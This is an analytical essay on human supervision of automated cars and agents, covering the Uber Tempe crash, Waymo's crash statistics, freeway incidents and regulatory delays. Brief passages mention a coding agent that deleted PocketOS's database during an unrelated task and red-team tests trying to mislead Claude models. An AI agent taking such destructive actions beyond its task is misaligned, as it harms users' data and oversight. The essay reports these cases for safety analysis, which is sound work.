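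The camera was supposed to trigger a warning after a driver had looked away for five seconds, enough time for a car at that speed to travel more than 500 feet. But a brief glance at the road restarted the count, so a driver could look away most of the time without a warning. The driver in San Antonio had repeatedly looked away, probably at the navigation screen. The system also couldn't tell whether a driver was watching the road or a phone held in front of it. The driver in Philadelphia may have been looking at a phone this way, and had also been drinking, which the camera wasn't designed to detect. Ford pointed to the alcohol and said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, Shepardson reported.

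Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 miles an hour, because false alarms could cause sudden braking. Ford also didn't expect the separate emergency braking to recognise stationary vehicles in conditions like these. The driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car, but the owner's manual did not mention this limit.

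Ford could fix the timer, and better software might recognise the phone. But as Mueller and colleagues point out, no technology on the market can tell what a driver is thinking, and someone can stare at the road without noticing a hazard.

Another approach is to keep the driver doing part of the work. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. In a survey of 1,260 owners, drivers with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

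### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator in the driver's seat hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The second person could also spot hazards and remind the first to pay attention. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more test cars. According to the NTSB, this change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as Cruise, used two people.

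The operator was streaming a television show on a phone during the trip. In 31.5 minutes on public roads, they looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards the object's past movement each time | Looks down |
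| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, then holds back from braking for one second | Is about to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Begins to steer |

Uber hadn't designed the software to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. It had included the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to act. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's own system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

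The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Uber did little to check that its operators were paying attention. A camera filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber also had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it considered such long distraction a typical effect of complacency. The operator had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. A defender of supervision can answer that the operator broke a clear rule against using a phone, which is different from attention that slowly fades. But Uber had caught 18 operators breaking that rule in the ten months up to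 February 2018, although it seldom looked. It therefore knew about the problem and still removed the second person from the car.

When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and limited the speed to 25 miles an hour. If the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber could have done much of this before the crash, but it would have needed more staff for each car.

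### How far attention can fall before a better system stops being safer

The calculation for a coding agent's missed commands works for cars too. If f is the number of failures per million miles that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, and m is the share of them that the supervisor misses, the crash rate is

H = f × m.

If the software fails a tenth as often, f falls to f/10. The crash rate still falls as long as the share of failures the supervisor misses stays below 10m.

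| Failures caught before | Failures missed before | Share the supervisor must still catch after a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 90% |
| 98% | 2% | 80% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |

A tenfold improvement can therefore lead to more uncaught failures only if the supervisor used to catch more than 90% of failures. A trained driver watching an unreliable prototype might do that well. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a tenfold improvement in the agent would reduce the number they missed even if they stopped paying attention entirely.

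Invented numbers show how the danger could rise and then fall as a car improves.

| Version | Failures per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Improved | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Much improved | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |

The middle version is the most dangerous, because it works well enough that the driver stops paying attention but still fails often enough to need supervision. Further improvement must eventually make the car safer, since the number of failures keeps falling while the share the driver misses cannot rise above 100%.

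The formula also helps explain why a good supervised record is hard to interpret. Suppose a car has one crash per million supervised miles. If its drivers catch 98% of failures, the car would have 50 crashes over the same distance unsupervised. If they catch half, it would have two.

A driver who reacts late may still reduce the force of a crash, so a failure can be partly caught. The remaining failures may also be harder to catch, because engineers often fix common and obvious faults first, which leaves the stranger and more sudden ones. In that case m would rise even if drivers stayed just as attentive.

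### Supervising plans instead of steps

Bainbridge thought nobody could check a computer's decisions one by one as it made them, because a computer can weigh more information than a person, and faster. A person could at most judge whether the results were acceptable. For a coding agent, that could mean reviewing its plan and its finished work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, so plans may need correcting often enough to keep a reviewer's attention.

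An agent can still take a harmful step while carrying out a sensible plan. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working on an unrelated task, so its user could have approved that task and still lost the data. Reviewing plans works best with an automatic check on each command and a way to undo mistakes. Reviewing plans offers little protection in a car, because approving a route doesn't stop the car from hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road.

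### Why remote assistance isn't supervision

A supervisor has to notice failures that the system misses, whereas the remote workers who advise stuck robotaxis usually respond only when the system requests help. In Tempe, the software didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened, so it would have had no reason to request help until it was too late to get an answer. Remote assistance can keep a stuck car from blocking a street, but it gives almost no protection against a hazard the car doesn't recognise. Regulators who require remote staff shouldn't count them as replacements for a safety driver.

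Remote assistants avoid much of the vigilance problem because each serves many cars and gets frequent requests. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy for 40% to 80% of a shift. But assistants can fall behind when many cars need help at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that some had to wait for an answer and added to the congestion.

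### Removing the supervisor

If a company removes the supervisor, as Waymo does, m becomes 1 and the crash rate equals f. To keep the crash rate the same, the software then has to fail 1/m times less often than it did under supervision, where m is the share of failures the supervisor missed. If the supervisor missed 2% of failures, the software has to fail 50 times less often.

Bainbridge's reasoning supports automatic protection wherever a failure leaves only a few seconds to respond, as in the Tempe crash, which left two to four. Bainbridge argued that if engineers can't make that protection reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process at all. Automatic protection doesn't require removing the person, however. Volvo's emergency braking, which boredom can't impair, could have worked alongside Uber's operator.

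Supervision is most useful early on, when a system fails often enough to keep people alert and the company can train them, limit their shifts and check what they are doing. The evidence for relying on ordinary customers later, when failures are rare and a camera can check only where they are looking, is much weaker. By then, a company should plan as if the driver will miss many of the remaining failures, and restrict the software to conditions it can handle without help.

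## What a safety record shows about conditions not yet tried

A company that has removed the human supervisor usually cites its crash record to justify widening unsupervised operation further. But that record comes from roads, speeds and software the company has already used, and the next expansion often changes at least one of them. The record's value as evidence depends on how many miles it covers and how closely they resemble the new ones.

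### How many miles a claim needs

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the fleet's death rate is about 3/n, and each death increases the number of miles required.

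| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to match the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 580 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 710 million |

A modest improvement takes much longer to show. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Chance alone can move a count of 43 by about 11, the full difference, so a shorter record couldn't reliably distinguish the fleet from human drivers.

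The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles on dry city streets has shown nothing about its death rate in snow.

### What less serious crashes show sooner

Measuring the rate of common events takes far fewer miles than measuring the rate of rare ones. The first three rates below are for human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates, and the last is the national death rate.

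| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A company can learn about injuries within months of entering a large city. To infer deaths from injuries, it has to assume that deaths fall roughly in proportion to them. That seems reasonable if the car avoids all kinds of crash equally well. But a car could avoid thousands of low-speed collisions and still occasionally crash at high speed, when people are much more likely to die.

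### Waymo's figures through June 2026

On its safety website, Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas with human driving in the same places. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Crashes with | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
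| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and local mileage, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo acknowledges that this share may vary between cities and that it can't easily estimate the uncertainty. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

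Results for a single city are much less certain. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion.

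Waymo's employees developed these methods, partly in peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The company benefits from a favorable result, but anyone can download the mileage and crash list and repeat the calculation.

Waymo has also changed which comparisons it makes. Waymo (2025) explains that it stopped displaying police-reported crashes because California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property. It then dropped its comparison of all crashes, including minor ones, after NHTSA changed which crashes companies must report. Both reasons are sound, but removing police-reported crashes also made Waymo's public page look better, because its advantage had been smaller for those crashes than for injuries (55% against 80% in an early study). Waymo kept the police-reported results in the downloadable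 files.

### Studies by the insurance industry

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. This removed the minor scrapes that companies have to report but ordinary drivers don't. Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met the test in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 203, so Waymo's total was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

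The study still relies on Waymo for the mileage, and two of its authors had earlier worked with Waymo employees on a checklist for such comparisons. The data include no deaths, but this is weak evidence of safety. Local human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends on the human benchmark. Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27, because they included the wider urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Their figures still imply that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes there, compared with 90% fewer in Waymo's own analysis.

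Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries in 25.3 million driverless miles. The claim rates were 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers in the same areas, and 86% and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. Newer cars' safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

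### What the critics dispute

In the Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) gathered objections from several researchers. One of them, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it wasn't directly responsible for either. That is more deaths per mile than the American average of roughly one per 80 million miles.

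Two events are too few to support much of a conclusion, however, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% below that average to more than four times that average. The calculation is also unfavourable to Waymo, because it counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, while the national figure divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, including the others in the same crashes. Raifman and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, both agreed that Waymo hadn't driven far enough for a clear answer. Philip Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles.

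*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, The Argument's reply to Zipper, called the cars "staggeringly safer". The two sides partly have different outcomes in mind. There is strong evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries on the streets it serves, but still little evidence on deaths.

Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo mostly drives on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Excluding freeways from the human figures only partly addresses this objection. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Mileage by speed limit wasn't available for either group, so the study couldn't adjust for the difference.

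Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes above a minimum severity, from Waymo and other companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. When the robotaxi had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so Waymo's best counterevidence is that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

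Another objection is that professional drivers would be a fairer comparison than a population that includes drunk drivers and teenagers. Waymo replies that there are no public data on professional drivers' crashes and mileage for a range of outcomes. City Journal argues that Waymo also does better than professional drivers when the statistics are comparable. The comparison with professional drivers matters most if robotaxis replace taxis rather than private cars.

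### Why Tesla's crash rates are harder to compare

Tesla's main safety figures for FSD include the effect of a supervising driver's corrections, and they compare Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing.

Human drivers' crash rates show how much such a mismatch can matter. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers' own airbags deploy in about 1.06 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted about 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in much the same areas. Comparing one group's airbag crashes with another group's police-reported crashes would therefore make the first group look nearly four times safer, even if both drove equally well. Tesla's mismatch is probably less severe, since fewer crashes lead to a tow than to a police report, but it biases the comparison in the same direction.

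Tesla's robotaxi record should be easier to interpret, because nobody in the car corrects the software. Tesla had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by October 2026. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about six or seven injury crashes over that distance on Austin's streets. A complete count of Tesla's injury crashes would therefore already be informative, provided Tesla also published its miles by city and road type. Researchers can't easily make up for the missing data by reading crash reports, as IIHS did, because Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold the crash descriptions.

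An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there wasn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw any conclusions. The lack of data also means nobody outside the companies can show that the robotaxis are dangerous.

### How an average hides a new condition

A company may publish an accurate total that conceals a serious problem. Suppose a hypothetical robotaxi fleet has driven 100 million miles on city streets and has just begun to use freeways.

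| Road | Fleet's miles | Fleet's incidents per million miles | Human incidents per million miles | Fleet's incidents | Human incidents over the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | 100 million | 0.8 | 2.0 | 80 | 200 |
| Freeways | 5 million | 3.0 | 1.0 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 105 million | 0.9 | 1.95 | 95 | 205 |

Overall, the fleet has 54% fewer incidents than human drivers would, but on freeways it has three times as many. If these rates held, its total would stay below the human total until it had covered 60 million freeway miles. By then it would have had 180 freeway incidents, 120 more than human drivers would have had.

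The remedy is to report the new condition separately. If the system had fifteen incidents over 5 million miles where human drivers would have five, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance, so that mileage would be enough to reveal the problem.

Waymo avoids this error by comparing only surface-street driving, and says it will analyse freeways once it has enough miles there. Its favourable figures therefore did not cover freeway driving when California's DMV found that it posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

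Much of Waymo's safety advantage can't carry over to freeways, because they have no ordinary intersections. Of the roughly 840 injury crashes Waymo avoided, about 390, or 46%, would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections. Its advantage is smaller in rear-end crashes, which can happen on any road. It had 88 that caused injuries, compared with 169 for human drivers.

### How far a record carries to another city

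Expanding to a new city with similar streets is a smaller change than starting to drive on freeways. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, although human drivers' rates in its five areas differ by more than a factor of three. This is good evidence that its driving carries over between large, mostly warm American cities.

Minor crashes vary more. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted the crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, and found 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix but 10.2 in Austin. Jang was working on an insurer's problem, which is how to set a price for a city where the cars have no record. The usual method, credibility weighting, estimates a city's rate as

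Z × (its own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average of all cities).

The weight Z on a city's own record rises towards 1 as the city accumulates miles, and rises faster if cities really do differ. Phoenix, with about 47 million miles, got a weight of only 0.46, so the method relied about as much on other cities as on Phoenix itself. Austin, with 7 million miles, got 0.12.

For cities without a record, Jang added a measure of how similar their streets, traffic and population are to those of cities with one. The 95% range for Denver ran from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles. Miami's ran from 0.05 to 11.3, so its upper end was more than 200 times its lower end. A hypothetical first million miles in Miami with no crashes cut the estimate by more than half, and one with three crashes roughly tripled it.

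These ranges illustrate the uncertainty better than they predict crash rates, because the model's central estimates were well below the observed rates in all four cities used to fit it. Jang also calculated that it would take about twelve cities to establish whether the similarity measure improves predictions. Until then, a company can reasonably guess that a new city is like Phoenix, but it still has to test that guess.

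### Why each update weakens the old record

A software update can change how every car in the fleet drives, even on familiar streets. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a good record with the old version doesn't rule out a dangerous fault in the new one. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty update might have been the cause. Waymo did not say whether it was, but Victor replied that the company rigorously tests every major update.

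Waymo combines all its software versions in its public comparison. It argues that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that recent miles make up most of the total. That is a fair statistical point, but a fault introduced last week would not show up in a total of 271 million miles.

A company with a large fleet can detect some faults quickly. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, and it drove roughly 4 million a week over the next three months. At its usual rate, it would have ten or eleven injury crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 21, enough to stand out. But a cautious company might install the update in only a twentieth of its cars first, and would then need well over a year to detect the same increase. A slow release exposes fewer people to a bad update but makes a moderately bad one harder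 to detect. If the company issues new versions every few weeks, none of them builds up a long record.

A safety record still counts for something after a software update, because most updates leave most of the software's behaviour unchanged and many correct known faults. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies, at different stages of Waymo's development, also found large reductions, of 64% in 2017 and 55% in 2024. A company that has changed its software many times without losing its safety advantage has shown that its testing usually catches bad updates. That is a reason to trust its next release, but a much weaker reason to trust the company in conditions its tests have never covered.

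### What should count as evidence for a widening

Before a company starts driving on a new kind of road, it can run simulations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. For example, a simulation of past freeway crashes might never test whether the software understands a row of traffic cones. Liu estimates that about 95% of automated cars' failures happen in situations that people find routine.

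Supervised tests in the new condition can find such failures even if the engineers did not anticipate them. These tests need trained specialists, and the company has to count each time a specialist takes over, as well as each crash. The tests should also use the software the company intends to release.

The next step is a small unsupervised fleet. In the invented example, where the true rate is 3.0 incidents per million freeway miles, the fleet would have a 95% chance of at least one incident in its first million miles. One incident would prove little, since a fleet as safe as people would still have a 63% chance of at least one. Over 3 million miles, the expected totals would be nine incidents for this fleet and three for one as safe as people, which are much easier to tell apart. The company should decide in advance how many incidents would make it stop, and should keep the software mostly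 unchanged until it can tell which rate is closer to its own.

Engineers can still use the old record to decide where to focus. If a car has avoided pedestrians well in five cities, they can spend less time on pedestrians in the sixth and more on whatever is new there. An outside reviewer can ask what share of the company's miles were driven in the proposed conditions with the current software. For a first launch on freeways or in snow, that share may be close to zero, however long the total record is.

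### Agent tests

The same arithmetic applies to coding agents. In the 2026 tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to mislead Claude models in auto mode succeeded. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%, so around 40 of 10,000 such attacks could still succeed. That limit holds only for attacks like those the testers devised. It doesn't cover new kinds of attack, which attackers have a reason to look for.

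Replacing the model is like a major software update. Most of the protection in those tests seems to have come from the Claude models, so if a vendor uses a different model with the same permission setting, the earlier result is no longer evidence that the product is safe.

Changes in what people use agents for can also make a test out of date. The share of Claude Code sessions spent operating live software grew from 14% to 21% in about half a year. To use invented rates, if an agent did serious damage in one of every 1,000 sessions spent writing code and one of every 100 spent operating live software, that shift would raise the overall rate of damage by 28% with no change in the agent. A benchmark made up only of coding tasks would not detect the increase.

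Coding-agent vendors have an advantage over carmakers because they can run thousands of test sessions on a new model in a closed environment before any customer uses it. They can also add tests for live databases before giving the agent access to one.

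## Whether authorities can narrow the limits in time

A company could reasonably ask for a lower standard of proof before a widening if someone can quickly reverse a mistake. Suppose the company can widen now or spend W days collecting proof first. If the widening is sound, each day of waiting gives up a benefit b. If it is a mistake, each day of operation does harm h until someone reverses it after T days. Where p is the chance of a mistake, widening now does better on average if

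(1 − p) × b × W > p × h × T.

Suppose W is 180 days and the daily benefit and harm are equal. If reversal takes six days, the company should go ahead even if the chance of a mistake is about 97%. If it takes six years and three months, that chance has to be below about 7%. When the daily harm is ten times the benefit, these limits fall to 75% and less than 1%. The argument therefore depends heavily on T, which runs from the day the mistake begins and so includes the time before anyone notices it.

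### Waymo's freeways from April to November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after carrying employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. About five months later, its cars began driving into closed work zones. The dates up to June come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the November dates come from Potter.

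| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | How the limits changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| May 18 | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
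| June 16 to July 29 | No entries listed | Waymo updated all 3,871 affected cars, began returning to freeways on June 25 and readmitted the public from July 29 |
| November 5 | Three entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame | None that day |
| November 6 | One tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | California's DMV barred driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11 |

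Passengers went about ten weeks without freeway rides. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes a "six-week recall", which matches the shorter time between the recall's publication and the return of public freeway rides.

According to the recall report, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. That answers part of what outsiders wanted to know in May. But Waymo left the form's cause field blank, and the report doesn't explain why more than a year of employee rides had not exposed the fault.

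Each fix dealt with the situation that had just gone wrong. After April, Waymo worked on planned closures with signs on the ramps. In May its cars entered a closed lane from the open lane beside it. The June update made cars better at recognising work zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the cars inside them. It also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a work zone. Police can run a traffic break anywhere on a freeway, driving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. On November 6 an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down.

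Waymo was confident enough in the June update to announce a return to freeways "across its entire service area, including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo. Public rides then ran for 99 days before the next reported entries. That gap was weak evidence that the update had worked, because the original service had run for about 150 days before the first entry on Waymo's list.

The entries also came in groups, since cars with the same software met the same closure and made the same mistake. If the first car to enter on May 18 had triggered an alert that closed the road to the others, the alert might have kept out as many as six of the seven. Only the company can react that quickly. An authority needs days to find out what happened, so it can do little about the first group.

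### The condition for return and Waymo's reply

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV's restriction covers driverless testing as well as the paid service. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will then decide whether the service can safely resume, but as of November 18 it had given no timetable. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. It can therefore collect the evidence the DMV requires without exposing road workers to an unsupervised car.

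The order became public on November 17. By then Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). California's order has no force in those cities, so people there depended on Waymo choosing to apply one state's finding everywhere.

Waymo replied that the entries on Highway 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and called them "largely isolated incidents". By Barmann's account, nobody was hurt in the earlier freeway incidents either, which makes 16 listed entries without a reported injury. If the entries were independent and equally risky, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an injury would be about 17% per entry. The real uncertainty is larger because some cars met the same closure, so their entries were not independent.

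"Isolated" is also hard to reconcile with four separate dates in seven months. A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The DMV based its order on the danger to construction workers and acted before anyone was hurt. Waiting for injuries could have made it more certain, but the restriction would have come too late for the people injured.

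### What each instrument can do

| Instrument | Trigger | Power | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit condition | A state authority finds that a service is unsafe | Bar certain roads or conditions, or suspend the permit | Days to weeks |
| Recall | The company decides there is a safety defect, or NHTSA orders a recall | Oblige the company to provide a free remedy | Five working days from decision to report, but the decision can take years |
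| Defect investigation | Complaints, crash reports or a petition | Demand records and press for a recall | Months to years |
| Crash-reporting order | A crash within 30 seconds of the system's use | Oblige companies to report, and fine them if they don't | Five days for serious crashes |

A permit condition is the only one of the four that can directly take a driverless service off a type of road within days. California has since made its permits more flexible. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones that driverless cars must leave and stay out of while responders deal with a public safety issue. A company whose cars break that rule may face restrictions or lose its permit.

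For a company that owns its fleet, a recall mostly records a change the company has already made. Waymo decided on the freeway recall on June 8 and reported it on June 12, more than three weeks after it had restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow but not stop at a flooded lane. Waymo had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps by April 20, and it filed that report on May 6. When Waymo reported the school-bus fault in December 2025, every affected car already had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

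The freeway update reached the whole fleet in two weeks. When customers own the cars, the company also has to write to them, normally within 60 days, and some may keep driving without the update. An installed update may also fail to fix the problem. By June 29 every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the remedy, but four months later three cars drove into a closure. NHTSA can investigate whether a recall worked, as it did after the Autopilot recall, but that starts another slow process.

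The cars usually stay on the road during an investigation. NHTSA opened its inquiry into FSD's performance in poor visibility in October 2024 and took 17 months to move it to the second stage. If a company refuses to recall its cars, NHTSA has to issue an initial decision, hear the company's side at a public meeting and then be ready to defend a final order in court. These steps protect companies from hasty or mistaken orders, but they also give NHTSA a strong reason to settle for a remedy the company will accept.

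### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021 because it had no reliable way to learn about crashes involving automated systems. The order covers driver assistance and driverless cars. It can shorten the time before NHTSA notices a problem, but it doesn't impose any restrictions itself.

In June 2025 the agency relaxed the order. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and operators of driverless cars can leave out collisions with less than $1,000 of property damage.

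Losing the tow-away reports could matter more than the four extra days, which are short compared with an investigation that lasts years. A crash that disables a car without setting off an airbag can reveal the same fault as a deadly one, and such crashes are more common. With fewer of them on file, NHTSA may need longer to see a pattern. The change does let agency staff spend less time on crashes with only minor damage.

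Waymo's freeway driving exposed a gap in the order, which covers only crashes. A company doesn't have to report a car that drives through a work zone at speed and hits nothing, so thirteen such entries could go unreported. In May, passengers' videos made the problem public within a day or so, but an empty car has nobody inside to film it. Requiring companies to also report a short list of dangerous events that don't involve a crash, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus, would give regulators earlier warning. Companies would have to agree on definitions, and an honest company with good detection would at first look worse than a careless one because it would report more events.

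### Six days and six years

| Case | Start of the delay | What ended it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2026 | Seven cars enter closed lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving | 1 day |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Three cars enter a closure | The DMV restricts the permit | 6 days |
| Cruise, 2023 | A car drags a pedestrian | The DMV suspends the permit | 22 days |
| Autopilot | NHTSA opens its investigation in August 2021 | Tesla recalls the software in December 2023 | 28 months |
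| Autopilot | The NTSB recommends limits in September 2017 | The same recall | 6 years and 3 months |

The six-day figure makes the DMV look faster than it was, because it is measured from the last group of entries. The November restriction came 214 days after the first listed entry in Phoenix. If the formula uses that delay, and benefit and harm are equal, the tolerable chance of a mistake falls from 97% to 46%. The 46% is somewhat too low, because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for part of that time.

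Judging NHTSA by the six-year delay is slightly unfair, because the NTSB based its recommendation largely on one crash. But the recall didn't confine Autopilot to suitable roads, so the delay on that point has not ended.

Much of the difference comes from whether the company needed a permit. Waymo needed California's permission to operate, so the DMV could withdraw part of it and leave it to Waymo to show that its cars were safe. Tesla needed no permission for Autopilot, so NHTSA had to build a case that the design was defective while Tesla kept selling it.

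The agencies also needed different facts. Anyone who saw a driverless car among traffic cones could tell that it had gone wrong, and the DMV didn't have to work out what a driver should have done. NHTSA had to work that out for hundreds of Autopilot crashes, using records that Tesla largely controlled. A human supervisor makes a fault harder to assign, and so slower to correct. Cruise's case suggests that an agency needs access to the facts even when it controls the permit. The DMV had the same kind of power over Cruise as over Waymo, but Cruise had not volunteered that its car dragged someone, and the suspension took more than three times as long.

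The effect on customers is another possible explanation. The November restriction gave some Waymo riders longer trips but left them with a taxi. Taking Autosteer away on most roads would have deprived about 2 million owners of a feature they used every day and, in many cases, had paid extra for. The few available cases are consistent with all of these explanations, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

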